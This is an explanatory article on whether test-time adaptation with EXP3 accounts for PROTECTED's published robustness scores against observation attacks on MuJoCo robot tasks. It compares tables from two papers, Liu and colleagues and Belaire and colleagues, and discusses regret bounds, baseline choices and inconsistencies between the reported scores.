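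The column-by-column maximum also appears in real results. Liu and colleagues used EXP3 to choose among three agents already trained with other methods: ATLA-PPO, PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR. On HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA-PPO had the highest unperturbed score (6,289) and WocaR had the highest score under PA-AD (4,269). The agent that chose among them scored 6,294 unperturbed and 4,328 under PA-AD, close to the best of the three in both columns.

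The policies can even all come from the same method. Across 21 PA-ATLA-PPO agents trained with the same settings on Walker2d, Liu and colleagues report a median score of 2,248 under PA-AD and a highest score of 3,561. An adaptive agent with policies from several such runs could gain hundreds of points by finding the ones that happened to turn out well.

### Reward feedback

To find the best policy for a column, the agent needs evidence about which condition it is in. In the example, policy A earns 7,000 without an attacker and 2,000 with one. An agent that knew these two numbers could detect the attack after a single episode with A. EXP3 doesn't know the returns in advance, so it takes longer, but it learns from the same signal, the true return of each episode.

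In Belaire and colleagues' problem, the agent has no information that it knows to be uncorrupted. The return gives PROTECTED one trustworthy number per episode, which the frozen agents in the same table don't receive. A frozen agent with memory may still detect an attack, but only from observations that the attacker has chosen.

PROTECTED benefits from feedback and a varied policy set only when it has both. With a single policy, EXP3 has nothing to choose between, which is why Liu and colleagues had to pool three existing agents before they could give them the same feedback. An agent with five policies and no feedback has no basis for choosing a different policy in each column, unless it can recognise the attack from its observations.

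### Episodes that the score leaves out

The agent pays for its search with poor returns early in the test. Suppose that the agent in the example spends 200 attacked episodes drawing its policies uniformly and the next 600 using C. Its average over the whole test is

$$\frac{200\times 3{,}400+600\times 4{,}400}{800}=4{,}150$$

Under attack, the same agent scores 4,400 counting only the last 50 episodes and 3,400 counting only the first 50. With no attacker, it scores 7,000 over the last 50, 5,767 over the first 50 and 6,692 over the whole test.

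These numbers are all valid, but they measure different things. The final score of 4,400 estimates how the agent will do if it keeps facing this attacker for a long time. The average of 4,150 includes the lower scores the agent got while adapting, so it is the better estimate if the agent will face the attacker for only 800 episodes. A reader who sees 4,400 next to a frozen agent's score can't tell that the adaptive agent scored lower during its first 200 episodes.

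The main results for PROTECTED are averages over 50 episodes per column. Liu and colleagues say the agent may need further adaptation steps, but they don't say whether these 50 episodes come after the search of up to 800 episodes that they report separately.

With no attacker on Walker2d, PROTECTED scored 6,319 with a standard deviation of only 31. An agent that switched evenly between two policies whose average returns differed by 500 would have a standard deviation of at least 250. This suggests that either the agent had largely settled on a policy before the 50 episodes began, or its policies all did about equally well without an attacker, in which case adaptation had little to add to the unattacked score. Under PA-AD, the standard deviation on Walker2d was 857, which could come from switching between policies or from a single policy under which the walker sometimes falls.

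Adaptation also makes the average less certain than its usual standard error suggests. The standard error assumes that the 50 returns are independent, but an adaptive agent's returns all depend on one learning history. If EXP3 settled on a poor policy, all 50 will be low. To measure this risk, the tester has to restart the agent with equal weights and repeat the adaptation several times.

### Extra experience of the environment

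The adaptation episodes also give the agent extra experience that other methods don't get. An episode of these robot tasks lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 800 episodes take at most 800,000 steps. The five policies together train for 7.5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and for 15 million on Ant. Adapting for one column of the main table for PROTECTED therefore adds at most 11 per cent to the training steps on the first three tasks, and about 5 per cent on Ant. However, the table has five columns. If the agent adapted for 800 full-length episodes in each, it would use 4 million steps, more than half as many as it trains for on the three smaller tasks.

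The extra experience looks even larger next to a method with a short training phase. Belaire and colleagues train their own agents for 900 episodes in total, barely more than PROTECTED is allowed for adapting to a single attacker.

These ratios probably understate the advantage, because the adaptation episodes involve the same attacker used for scoring. A frozen agent may have trained for millions of steps, but never against that attacker. However, PROTECTED uses the adaptation episodes only to adjust its five probabilities. A method that retrained its networks on the same episodes could adapt much more closely to the attacker.

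### How many episodes does EXP3 need?

Liu and colleagues take their guarantee for EXP3 from Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. With $K$ policies and $T$ episodes, the agent's expected shortfall per episode, compared with always using the best policy in the set, is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

Here $H$ is the maximum return of an episode. For $K=5$, $K\ln K$ is about 8.05, which gives these limits:

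| Adaptation episodes $T$ | Largest average shortfall, as a share of $H$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 179% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 800 | 20% |
| 12,900 | 5% |

If returns lie between 0 and $H$, no agent can fall short by more than $H$, so the bound rules nothing out until about $T=33$. Belaire and colleagues tested PROTECTED with only ten adaptation episodes, an average of two tries per policy, so this theorem does not support any improvement there. The guarantee is still weak at 800 episodes. For the invented example, with three policies and a maximum return of 7,000, it guarantees an average return under attack of at least 3,501, compared with 3,400 for the uniform draw.

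A tester who fixes $T$ in advance can choose a better learning rate, which lowers the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The bound is then 14 per cent at 800 episodes, and lowering it to 5 per cent takes about 6,400 episodes.

The theorem may also not cover PROTECTED's exact procedure. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove it for a version of EXP3 that uses losses, meaning how far each payoff falls short of the maximum, and one step of the proof requires the estimated losses to be non-negative. PROTECTED's published rule puts the returns themselves into the exponential. If returns are positive, a policy then gains weight whenever the agent draws it, even if it performs badly. The original EXP3 counteracted such problems by drawing an option uniformly at random in a small share of rounds. PROTECTED's rule omits this step, so the constant in the bound may not carry over.

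In practice, EXP3 seems to need fewer episodes than the bound implies. Belaire and colleagues report that it converged in fewer than 800 episodes in most environments.

One reason is that the bound has to hold for every possible sequence of payoffs. Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), describes it as a worst-case bound that is optimal up to a logarithmic factor in the number of options. "Optimal" here refers to how the loss shrinks as $T$ grows. For five policies and 800 episodes, the lower limit that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove for any algorithm is only about 0.4 per cent of $H$, one-fiftieth of the guarantee, so EXP3 could still do much better than 20 per cent.

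The difficult case behind that lower limit looks very different from a robot task. Each option gives either the full reward or none. With five options and 800 rounds, one option gives the reward 58 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, so a player needs many rounds to tell them apart. Two walking policies may have average returns that differ by 1,000, while single episodes vary by only a few hundred. A handful of tries is then enough to tell which is better, although EXP3 uses the evidence less directly than comparing averages would.

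The attacker in each column is usually fixed too, which makes the problem easier. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that an upper-confidence rule's total regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$ when each option's payoffs come from an unchanging distribution. Going from 800 to 8,000 episodes raises $\ln T$ by about a third, whereas $\sqrt T$ more than triples. This result concerns a different algorithm, but it shows that a fixed attacker is a much easier problem than the one EXP3 was designed for. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) points out that, in bandit problems generally, even the usual guarantee may fail against an attacker that reacts to the agent's earlier choices.

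Finally, the bound is a share of the maximum return, and the returns of the policies in a set may differ by much less than that. In the invented example, choosing a policy uniformly at random gives a return under attack only 1,000 below that of the best policy, or 14 per cent of $H$, before the agent has learned anything.

### The limit on what adaptation can add

Against a given attacker, an agent that only chooses among policies can't have a higher expected return than the best of them. If every policy in the example earned 2,000 under attack, the adapted agent would also earn 2,000, whether it adapted for 800 episodes or 8,000.

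This limits how much of PROTECTED's performance adaptation can explain. Belaire and colleagues attribute its high unperturbed scores, which on some tasks exceed those of plain PPO, to test-time adaptation. On Walker2d, for instance, they report 6,319 for PROTECTED and 5,002 for PPO. But EXP3 could reach 6,319 only if at least one of the five networks already averaged about that much without an attacker, so training must have produced such a network, even if adaptation may have found it. This is plausible because the first policy trains against whichever attacker does the least harm, which is close to ordinary training without an attacker.

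Adding a policy to the set can raise the limit but never lower it, because it can't reduce the maximum in any column. Liu and colleagues tested sets of three, five and seven policies, and the larger sets scored higher under PA-AD on all four tasks. But larger sets take longer to search. At 800 episodes, the EXP3 bound rises from 13 per cent of $H$ for three policies to 20 per cent for five and 26 per cent for seven.

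The limit applies only if the agent and the individual policies face the same attacker, and a column headed "PA-AD" usually doesn't meet this condition, because each agent faces its own trained attacker. A policy tested alone faces an attacker that specialises in its weaknesses, whereas a fixed attacker of an adaptive agent has to do well against whichever policy the agent settles on. In symbols,

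$$\max_k\,\min_\nu J(\pi^k,\nu)\;\le\;\min_\nu\,\max_k J(\pi^k,\nu)$$

The left side is the best score that any policy in the set achieves against its own worst attacker. The right side is the fully adapted agent's score against the worst fixed attacker for the set as a whole. The right side can be larger, so an adaptive agent can score higher under PA-AD than any of its policies did alone. This probably explains why, on Walker2d, an agent that used EXP3 to choose among ATLA-PPO, PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR scored 3,158 under PA-AD, while the best of the three scored 2,722 by itself.

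## How much do the published scores change when adaptation is switched off?

Belaire and colleagues tested PROTECTED without its adaptation and published 16 pairs of scores, covering four tasks under four conditions. The version without adaptation scored lower in 15 of them. Under PA-AD, its return was 23 to 47 per cent lower than the full method's. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to adaptation, because half of the full method's scores seem to come from a different experiment, with other attackers and possibly other trained policies. Liu and colleagues had not run this test themselves. In their closest control, they kept adaptation on and also applied it to a pool of older agents.

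### The design of the re-evaluation

For each method, Belaire and colleagues report the mean over five agents trained from different random seeds, with 50 test episodes each. The attack budget on every task was 0.15 for MAD and 0.1 for PGD, but they don't state it for PA-AD. They assumed a separate PA-AD attacker for each policy in PROTECTED's set and sampled among these attackers during the test.

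The researchers left PROTECTED out of their tests with two other planning attacks. Those attackers learn against a fixed agent, and the researchers were unsure how to use them fairly on an agent that keeps changing.

Their main results include two versions of PROTECTED. They print the full method's scores in grey and leave them out when bolding the best result. Under PA-AD on Walker2d, for example, A3B's 4,931 is in bold although the full PROTECTED scored 5,803. The second version, Protected†, sets the number of adaptation episodes, T, to 1. With T = 1, EXP3 never uses a return, so the agent should draw each of its five policies with equal probability. The paper doesn't specify whether the agent drew a new policy for every test episode or kept one throughout. An appendix adds a third version with ten adaptation episodes.

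### The scores with and without adaptation

The table shows the average returns that Belaire and colleagues published for the three versions of PROTECTED and for A3B, their own best method. They didn't test the T = 10 version under PGD.

| Condition | Task | T = 1 (Protected†) | T = 10 | Full PROTECTED | Gain, full over T = 1 | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | Hopper | 3,573 | 3,691 | 3,652 | +2% | 3,766 |
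| | Walker2d | 5,019 | 6,001 | 6,319 | +26% | 5,341 |
| | HalfCheetah | 4,777 | 5,722 | 7,095 | +49% | 5,538 |
| | Ant | 4,620 | 4,747 | 5,769 | +25% | 5,580 |
| MAD | Hopper | 2,398 | 3,314 | 2,512 | +5% | 3,370 |
| | Walker2d | 3,887 | 3,410 | 5,148 | +32% | 5,025 |
| | HalfCheetah | 4,551 | 5,296 | 4,792 | +5% | 4,986 |
| | Ant | 4,264 | 4,688 | 4,440 | +4% | 4,071 |
| PGD | Hopper | 2,215 | – | 2,221 | +0.3% | 3,465 |
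| | Walker2d | 3,613 | – | 4,720 | +31% | 5,292 |
| | HalfCheetah | 3,997 | – | 4,680 | +17% | 5,110 |
| | Ant | 4,368 | – | 4,228 | −3% | 4,418 |
| PA-AD | Hopper | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,896 | +31% | 2,580 |
| | Walker2d | 4,480 | 5,520 | 5,803 | +30% | 4,931 |
| | HalfCheetah | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,411 | +89% | 4,478 |
| | Ant | 3,103 | 4,186 | 4,312 | +39% | 3,205 |

Adaptation makes the largest difference under PA-AD. Walker2d is the only task where the gain is similar in all four conditions. On Hopper, the full method is hardly better than the T = 1 version except under PA-AD.

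Ant under PGD is the one exception to the general pattern, with the version without adaptation scoring 140 points higher. Both scores have a plus-minus figure of a little under 500. Belaire and colleagues call it "the standard deviation from the mean for each method", which could refer to single episodes or to the five trained agents. If it refers to episodes, the difference is about three times its standard error, but if it refers to agents, the difference is only about half its standard error and could easily be chance.

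The PROTECTED paper describes the T = 1 version as robust because attacks lower its score only a little, though its unperturbed scores are low. This is true of HalfCheetah and Ant under MAD. Under PA-AD, the T = 1 version loses 38 per cent of its unperturbed score on Hopper, 51 per cent on HalfCheetah and 33 per cent on Ant. The loss is small only on Walker2d, at 11 per cent. With ten adaptation episodes, the losses on the four tasks are between 8 and 21 per cent. Adaptation therefore also improves PROTECTED's results when robustness is measured by the relative drop under attack.

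### The ranking depends on the number of adaptation episodes

Under PA-AD, A3B beats the T = 1 version on all four tasks and loses to the T = 10 version on all four. Two of these eight results are close. On Ant, A3B leads the T = 1 version by 102 points, with a standard deviation of 275 for A3B. On HalfCheetah, the T = 10 version leads A3B by 44 points, with a standard deviation of 450. On Hopper and Walker2d, all four gaps are between 370 and 641 points.

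The ranking also changes outside PA-AD. Across the conditions with no attacker, MAD and PA-AD, A3B is compared with each version 12 times. It scores higher than the T = 1 version in 11 of those comparisons, but higher than the T = 10 version and the full method in only four each.

Belaire and colleagues write that their methods beat both the full PROTECTED and Protected† under MAD and PGD in every environment except Ant. But in their own results for Walker2d under MAD, the full PROTECTED scored 5,148, more than their A3B (5,025) or A2B (4,636).

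The T = 1 version, Protected†, also ranks lower against the other defences. Under PA-AD, the full PROTECTED has the highest score on three tasks and the second highest on HalfCheetah. Among the seven frozen methods, Protected† comes second on Walker2d and Ant, but sixth on Hopper and HalfCheetah, ahead of only plain PPO.

### Half of the full method's scores come from an earlier experiment

For the full PROTECTED with no attacker and under PA-AD, Belaire and colleagues report exactly the same means and standard deviations as Liu and colleagues' original results. A new run would not reproduce all 16 numbers, so Belaire and colleagues almost certainly copied them. Liu and colleagues published no results for MAD or PGD, so the full method's scores under those two attacks must be new. The scores for T = 1 and T = 10 are also new.

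The median gain from adaptation is 30 per cent over the eight comparisons where the full method's scores are copied, and 5 per cent over the eight where Belaire and colleagues apparently ran both versions. The gap may arise because adaptation helps less against MAD and PGD. But the copied scores also come from tests with different attackers, and perhaps different policies.

The full method probably faced better-trained PA-AD attackers. Liu and colleagues trained their attackers for 10 million steps on Ant and 5 million on the other tasks, and reported the result of the strongest of 108. Belaire and colleagues trained theirs for 500 episodes, or at most 500,000 steps. If the T = 1 version scored lower even against weaker attackers, the published gap understates the effect of adaptation.

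The attack budget may have had the opposite effect. If Belaire and colleagues set PA-AD to 0.15 on every task, as they did for MAD, their T = 1 agent had to withstand changes twice as large on Hopper and three times as large on Walker2d as in Liu and colleagues' tests. The smaller budget probably explains why PA-AD lowers the full method's scores on those two tasks less than MAD or PGD does, even though PA-AD plans ahead and they don't.

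Both papers tested WocaR as a frozen agent, so the difference between its two scores roughly indicates how much scores differ between the papers for reasons other than adaptation. The table shows the change in WocaR's score from Liu and colleagues' paper to Belaire and colleagues', next to the change from the full PROTECTED to the T = 1 version.

| Task | WocaR, no attacker | PROTECTED, no attacker | WocaR, PA-AD | PROTECTED, PA-AD |
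|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −13% | −2% | −7% | −24% |
| Walker2d | +11% | −21% | +43% | −23% |
| HalfCheetah | −13% | −33% | −3% | −47% |
| Ant | −3% | −20% | −12% | −28% |

PROTECTED's score falls further than WocaR's in seven of the eight comparisons, so differences between the experiments probably don't explain the whole loss. But WocaR's scores shift by more than 10 per cent in five of the eight, so the exact percentages for PROTECTED are not very reliable.

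Comparing T = 1 with T = 10 avoids this problem, because Belaire and colleagues seem to have run both. Under PA-AD, ten adaptation episodes raise the score by 46 per cent on Hopper, 23 per cent on Walker2d, 94 per cent on HalfCheetah and 35 per cent on Ant. This is good evidence that adaptation helps a lot against PA-AD.

The gains without perturbations are less certain. Ten episodes add about 20 per cent on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but only 3 per cent on Hopper and Ant. On Ant, the full method is 1,149 points ahead of the T = 1 version, and ten episodes recover 127 of those points. Either the agent needs longer to find its best policy there, or most of the difference has another cause.

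### Scores that don't fit together

The T = 10 version beats the full method in six of the 12 comparisons, including all three on Hopper, although an agent that adapts for longer should do at least as well on average against a fixed attacker. Under PA-AD on Hopper, the T = 10 version scored 3,221 and the full method 2,896. Different attackers could explain that gap, since the full method's score is copied. They can't easily explain the gap under MAD on the same task, where the scores were 3,314 and 2,512, because both are new. The two versions may have used different sets of trained policies.

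On Walker2d under MAD, the score falls from 3,887 with T = 1 to 3,410 with T = 10, then rises to 5,148 for the full method. The dip could be real, since EXP3's early estimates are noisy enough to favour a poor policy after ten episodes, or it could be chance. If the published standard deviations describe the spread among five trained agents, the fall is about 1.4 times its standard error. Belaire and colleagues conclude that Hopper and Ant become robust within ten episodes while Walker2d does not. This holds for MAD, but under PA-AD the Walker2d agent gains 1,040 points.

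The HalfCheetah scores under MAD contain at least one copying error. The main results give 4,551 ± 843 for the T = 1 version, but the appendix gives 3,997 ± 285, the same score that the main results give for PGD. Another appendix table gives 4,551 ± 843 for T = 10, but the T = 10 score is 5,296 ± 411 elsewhere. Depending on which entries are correct, ten adaptation episodes add 554, 745 or 1,299 points.

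This error also affects the claim by Belaire and colleagues that A3B copes better with larger attacks. They raised the MAD budget from 0.15 to 0.3 on HalfCheetah and found that the T = 10 version lost 47 per cent of its score, while A3B lost 22 per cent. But the T = 10 series begins with the disputed 4,551, so it may show the version without adaptation. A3B lost less on Hopper too, 14 per cent compared with 22 per cent for PROTECTED, but the starting scores there also differ from those published elsewhere in the paper, by 170 points for PROTECTED and 142 for A3B.

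Liu and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. Their main results give PROTECTED 5,803 ± 857 under PA-AD on Walker2d, but a later table of median results gives 4,239 ± 295. If the lower score were right, adaptation would not help there, since the T = 1 version scored 4,480. The lower score is probably a mistake, because the same mean and standard deviation appear in the row above as the best result for WocaR, and the Ant scores in that table repeat a WocaR entry in the same way. A third table also gives 5,803 for PROTECTED.

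No other group seems to have published a rerun of PROTECTED with and without adaptation in 2025 or 2026. Such a rerun would take a lot of compute by current standards. For each method on each task, Andam and colleagues trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, which took about 935 CPU-hours. At that rate, attacking three versions of PROTECTED on four tasks would take more than 11,000 CPU-hours, not counting the time to train the agents.

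### Did the scored episodes come after the adaptation?

The T = 1 results help to answer whether Liu and colleagues' 50 scored episodes came before or after the agent had settled on a policy. On HalfCheetah without an attacker, the full method averaged 7,095 with a standard deviation of 88. Suppose that the T = 1 version drew evenly from the same five policies and averaged 4,777. If the best policy averages 7,095, the other four average

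$$\frac{5\times 4{,}777-7{,}095}{4}\approx 4{,}198$$

One episode at that level among 50 would raise the standard deviation to about 400. An agent that starts with equal weights would draw several such episodes early, so the 50 scored episodes must have come after most of the adaptation. The released code should show whether they did.

This reasoning assumes that both versions had the same policy set, and the published standard deviations for the T = 1 version give some reason to doubt that. When an agent draws evenly from five policies, the standard deviation of its returns is at least half the distance between the best policy's average and the overall average. Under this assumption, it should be at least 1,159 on HalfCheetah, 650 on Walker2d and 575 on Ant, but Belaire and colleagues report 360, 87 and 32.

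The mismatch largely disappears if the published figures describe the spread among the five agents' averages, because an average over 50 random draws varies much less than a single return. It varies by about 164 on HalfCheetah, 92 on Walker2d and 81 on Ant. Alternatively, each T = 1 agent may have kept to one policy for the whole test, or its set may never have contained a policy as good as Liu and colleagues' best one. In the last case, part of the gap between the two versions comes from training and would remain even if both could adapt.

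### Does adaptation explain the lead over plain PPO?

In Belaire and colleagues' results with no attacker, the full PROTECTED method outscores undefended PPO by 1,317 points on Walker2d, 1,301 on HalfCheetah and 149 on Ant. Without adaptation, it is level with PPO on Walker2d and about 1,000 points behind on HalfCheetah and Ant. This seems to confirm their view that adaptation explains the lead.

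Adaptation can only find a good policy if training has already produced one, so part of the explanation must be PROTECTED's training or a weak PPO baseline.

PROTECTED's lead over PPO on HalfCheetah depends entirely on which PPO baseline is used. Belaire and colleagues' PPO agent scored 5,794, but Zhang and colleagues' PPO agent scored 7,117 in 2021, slightly more than the full PROTECTED. On Ant, Zhang and colleagues' agent scored 5,687, only 82 points less than PROTECTED. PROTECTED has a large lead over both baselines only on Walker2d, where it scored 6,319 and the two PPO agents scored 4,472 and 5,002.

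Longer training could explain much of that remaining lead. PROTECTED's fifth policy on Walker2d builds on the training of the four before it, for a total of 7.5 million steps. Belaire and colleagues trained their own agents for at most 900,000 steps, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for PPO. A PPO agent trained for 7.5 million steps and then frozen would be a better baseline. Recurrent memory is an unlikely explanation, because PROTECTED's original Walker2d policies have none.

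The choice of training algorithm also matters. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports results for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. After 3 million steps on Ant, a single undefended SAC policy averaged 6,583 without an attacker, compared with 5,769 for the full PROTECTED. The SAC average covers only 20 episodes, and its standard error of about 414 is roughly half the lead. A defended SAC policy scored 6,719 with a standard deviation of 66. Its lowest average under any of the paper's attacks was 2,757, while the undefended policy fell to −1,953. A single policy can therefore beat PROTECTED's unperturbed score on Ant without choosing among policies during the test.

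Drawing policies at random also partly explains the T = 1 version's low unperturbed scores. The first policy in the set is trained much as it would be without an attacker, so it should do well in this condition, but a uniform draw uses it in only one episode out of five. A frozen agent that always used it might keep much of the lead on Walker2d, but neither paper reports the scores of the individual policies.

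## Is the gain an artefact or a real ability of the method?

The gain is real in the sense that PROTECTED earns more once it has met the same attacker many times and seen its return after each episode. It becomes misleading when it appears in a score table as evidence that one training method produces more robust policies than another. Liu and colleagues care mostly about the ability to adapt, and Belaire and colleagues mostly about the comparison. Belaire and colleagues supported their side with a control experiment that took adaptation away from PROTECTED, while Liu and colleagues supported theirs with one that gave it to older agents.

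### The argument for adapting

Most robust training aims at the worst attacker. Liu and colleagues write this goal as minimising a policy's exploitability:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\nu}J(\pi',\nu)-\min_{\nu}J(\pi,\nu)$$

The first term is the best worst-case return that any policy can reach, and the second is the worst-case return of $\pi$. The formula does not include returns against weaker attackers. Two policies that both earn 2,000 against their worst attackers are therefore equally exploitable, even if one earns 7,000 with no attacker and the other earns 4,500. Liu and colleagues object that engineers then use such a policy in every episode, including the many where they expect a weak attack or none.

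In published tests by Belaire and colleagues, WocaR, which trains for the worst case, scored lower than undefended PPO when there was no attacker. The gap was 24 per cent on Hopper, 8 per cent on Walker2d, 10 per cent on HalfCheetah and 4 per cent on Ant. Under the PA-AD attack, WocaR scored at least 2,200 points more than PPO on every task. By these scores, PPO is the better choice for an operator who cares only about average return if PA-AD is active in fewer than about 31 per cent of episodes on Hopper, 11 per cent on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 6 per cent on Ant.

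An adaptive agent doesn't have to make this choice in advance, but only if attacks come in long runs, because past returns can't predict attacks that come at random. The rarity of attacks is therefore a weaker reason for adaptation than Liu and colleagues' argument suggests.

Computing power is not an obstacle, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage over retraining a network during deployment.

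The need for a trustworthy reward is harder to meet outside the simulator. A deployed walking robot would have to measure its own progress, and the attacker may alter its speed readings. The need is easier to meet when something other than the robot measures the return, such as a warehouse system that records each parcel the robot delivers.

### The argument against

Belaire and colleagues raise the practical objection, for industrial control as well as driving, that an agent learning under attack can fail before it adapts. A frozen agent that fails under some attack also fails in its first episode and keeps failing, whereas PROTECTED may stop. But adaptation can't undo the first failure, so an improvement that depends on having crashed is worth very little where a single crash is unacceptable.

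The robot benchmarks can't settle whether the gain is an artefact or a real ability, because the simulator starts each episode with an undamaged robot. After a fall, the robot loses only the reward it would have collected in the rest of that episode. Simulated driving is closer to the case Belaire and colleagues have in mind. They tested their own two methods and five others on four driving tasks, but published no scores for PROTECTED on those tasks. Their objection is reasonable, but they support it with an argument about driving, not a measured failure.

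Their other objection is that only PROTECTED learns from its test episodes. Researchers can address this by withholding the test returns from PROTECTED, as Belaire and colleagues did with Protected†, or by providing them to every method compared, as Liu and colleagues had tried the year before.

### Older agents with the same selector

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether their scores came from the new training method or from the reward feedback alone. To test this, they pooled three older agents (ATLA-PPO, PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR) and used EXP3 to select among them. The table below shows the scores under PA-AD, and its first column is a simple average of the three agents' separate scores.

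| Task | Average of the three | Best of the three (WocaR) | Pool with EXP3 | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,111 | 2,579 | 2,627 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 2,065 | 2,722 | 3,158 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,562 | 4,269 | 4,328 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 2,123 | 3,164 | 3,246 | 4,312 |

The pool beats WocaR alone by 16 per cent on Walker2d and by 1 to 3 per cent on the other tasks. In the milder conditions (no attacker, random noise and Robust SARSA), the pool's score is within 1 per cent of its best member's on every task. Under SA-RL, the gain is 8 per cent on Walker2d and at most about 2 per cent elsewhere.

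The gains are small because one agent in the pool, WocaR, is usually the best. Across the four tasks and five conditions, it has the highest score of the three agents in 17 of 20 cases, and PA-ATLA-PPO has the highest in the other three. Always using WocaR would do nearly as well as choosing carefully among the agents. The value of adaptation therefore depends on how different the policies are.

The control supports Liu and colleagues' main claim on two tasks. With the same kind of feedback, PROTECTED scores 84 per cent more than the pool on Walker2d and 33 per cent more on Ant, so feedback alone can't explain its lead there. Adaptation may still contribute substantially to PROTECTED's scores, because the same selector may help far more when it has a more varied set to choose from.

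The evidence is weaker on the other two tasks. PROTECTED leads the pool by 269 points on Hopper, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, and by 83 points on HalfCheetah, less than one standard error. Under SA-RL on HalfCheetah, the pool scored 5,369 and PROTECTED 5,089, although Liu and colleagues describe their results as consistently better than the pool's.

The pool was also smaller, with three policies against PROTECTED's five. Liu and colleagues report that a three-policy version of PROTECTED still beat the older methods under PA-AD, but they compared it with the older agents one at a time. Comparing this version with the three-agent pool would have removed the difference in size.

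### Choosing among training runs

Selecting the best of several trained agents before the test starts can also raise scores a lot. Liu and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and compared the median agent under PA-AD with the best one. On Walker2d, the median WocaR agent scored 2,722 and the best scored 4,239, a gain of 56 per cent without any test-time adaptation. This is more than three times what EXP3 added to the pool on the same task.

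| Task | WocaR, median | WocaR, best | PROTECTED, median | PROTECTED, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,579 | 3,284 | 2,896 | 3,057 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 4,239 | 5,803 | 6,052 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 4,579 | 4,411 | 4,533 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 4,273 | 4,312 | 4,406 |

PROTECTED's medians for Walker2d and Ant come from the paper's main results, because the appendix gives WocaR's best scores in their place, apparently by mistake.

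On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the best WocaR agent outscores the best PROTECTED agent. On Ant, it scores 39 points below PROTECTED's median. PROTECTED's advantage on these three tasks is mostly reliability, since its median agent scores within 6 per cent of its best. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary robust training often gets stuck on a mediocre solution. Their own training is less likely to get stuck, because it rewards each new policy for doing well where the earlier ones do badly.

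Selection could produce the same pattern, because the comparison gives PROTECTED five attempts per agent and WocaR one. If the five policies in a PROTECTED agent were independent training runs, and EXP3 always found the best of them, the median PROTECTED agent would end up with a policy at about the 87th percentile of single runs. This is because the chance that all five fall below that percentile is $0.87^5\approx 0.5$. The median WocaR agent is at the 50th percentile by definition. PROTECTED's policies aren't independent, since each starts as a copy of the one before, so the advantage from selection is probably smaller.

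The best-run scores, in turn, are biased in WocaR's favour, because Liu and colleagues picked the best agents by their scores under attack and then reported those same scores. PA-AD also trains a new attacker for each agent, so an agent can rank first out of 21 because its attackers trained badly. To select fairly, researchers would have to choose the agent using one group of attackers and score it using another.

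### Is Protected† a fair frozen version?

For Protected†, Belaire and colleagues switched adaptation off literally, by drawing policies uniformly at random. But an engineer who had to freeze PROTECTED would be unlikely to do this. Training keeps a policy if it does better than the other policies against some attacker, however badly it does against the rest of the attackers, because the selector is supposed to stop using it when it does badly. A uniform draw uses each unsuitable policy as often as each suitable one.

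The older pool gives an idea of how much the choice of baseline matters. Under PA-AD, EXP3 raised the pool's score over the average of its three members by 24 per cent on Hopper, 53 per cent on Walker2d, 22 per cent on HalfCheetah and 53 per cent on Ant, but over the best member by the 1 to 16 per cent reported above. A random draw would probably score somewhat more than the average, because one attacker would have to deal with all three agents at once. For PROTECTED, only the comparison with a random draw exists, and the gains under PA-AD range from 30 to 89 per cent. Adaptation might add far less over its best single policy.

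A better frozen version would fix the choice before the test, using attackers from training. Let $\hat\nu_1,\dots,\hat\nu_m$ be these attackers, together with the case of no attacker. The researchers would estimate each policy's return against each of them and then choose the probabilities

$$\hat\omega\in\arg\max_{\omega}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{k}\omega_k\,J(\pi^k,\hat\nu_j)$$

These probabilities give the highest return against whichever of the known attackers does the most damage. Testing each of five policies against four training attackers and with no attacker, at 50 episodes per pair, takes 1,250 episodes, or at most 1.25 million steps. That is a sixth of PROTECTED's training on the three smaller tasks. An operator who expected few attacks could maximise a weighted average of the returns instead of the minimum. However, PROTECTED's training attackers are trained to make the new policy look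 useful rather than to do the most damage, so the researchers might have to train some more damaging ones.

In the invented example with policies A, B and C, this rule would always choose C. The frozen agent would then earn 4,400 under attack, the same as the adapted agent, while an agent that draws its policy uniformly at random earns 3,400. The apparent loss of 1,000 points from switching off adaptation would therefore come entirely from the random draw. But with no attacker, the frozen agent would earn 4,800 and the adapted agent 7,000. Better selection before the test can't recover those 2,200 points without lowering the return under attack.

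In Belaire and colleagues' results, PROTECTED outscored A3B under PA-AD on all four tasks when given ten adaptation episodes, so each of its policy sets probably contained at least one policy that could do so on its own. It is unknown whether anyone could have identified that policy before the test, and it might do worse against an attacker trained to exploit it alone.

Belaire and colleagues could easily have run the opposite control by letting EXP3 choose among their A3B agents. They trained five from different random seeds, and PROTECTED also has five policies. The gain would probably have been modest. If the published standard deviations describe the spread among the five agents, and that spread is roughly normal, the best agent would score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Under PA-AD, that is about 80 points on HalfCheetah, 110 on Hopper, 190 on Walker2d and 320 on Ant.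 A3B would still score below the published results for the full version of PROTECTED on every task except HalfCheetah.

### First and repeated encounters

Much of the dispute comes from using one word, robustness, for two different quantities. One is the return that an agent earns the first time it meets an attacker. The other is the return it earns after meeting the same attacker many times. If $\omega^1$ holds the agent's starting probabilities, these are

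$$J_{\text{first}}(\nu)=\sum_k\omega^1_k\,J(\pi^k,\nu),\qquad J_{\text{repeated}}(\nu)=\max_k J(\pi^k,\nu)$$

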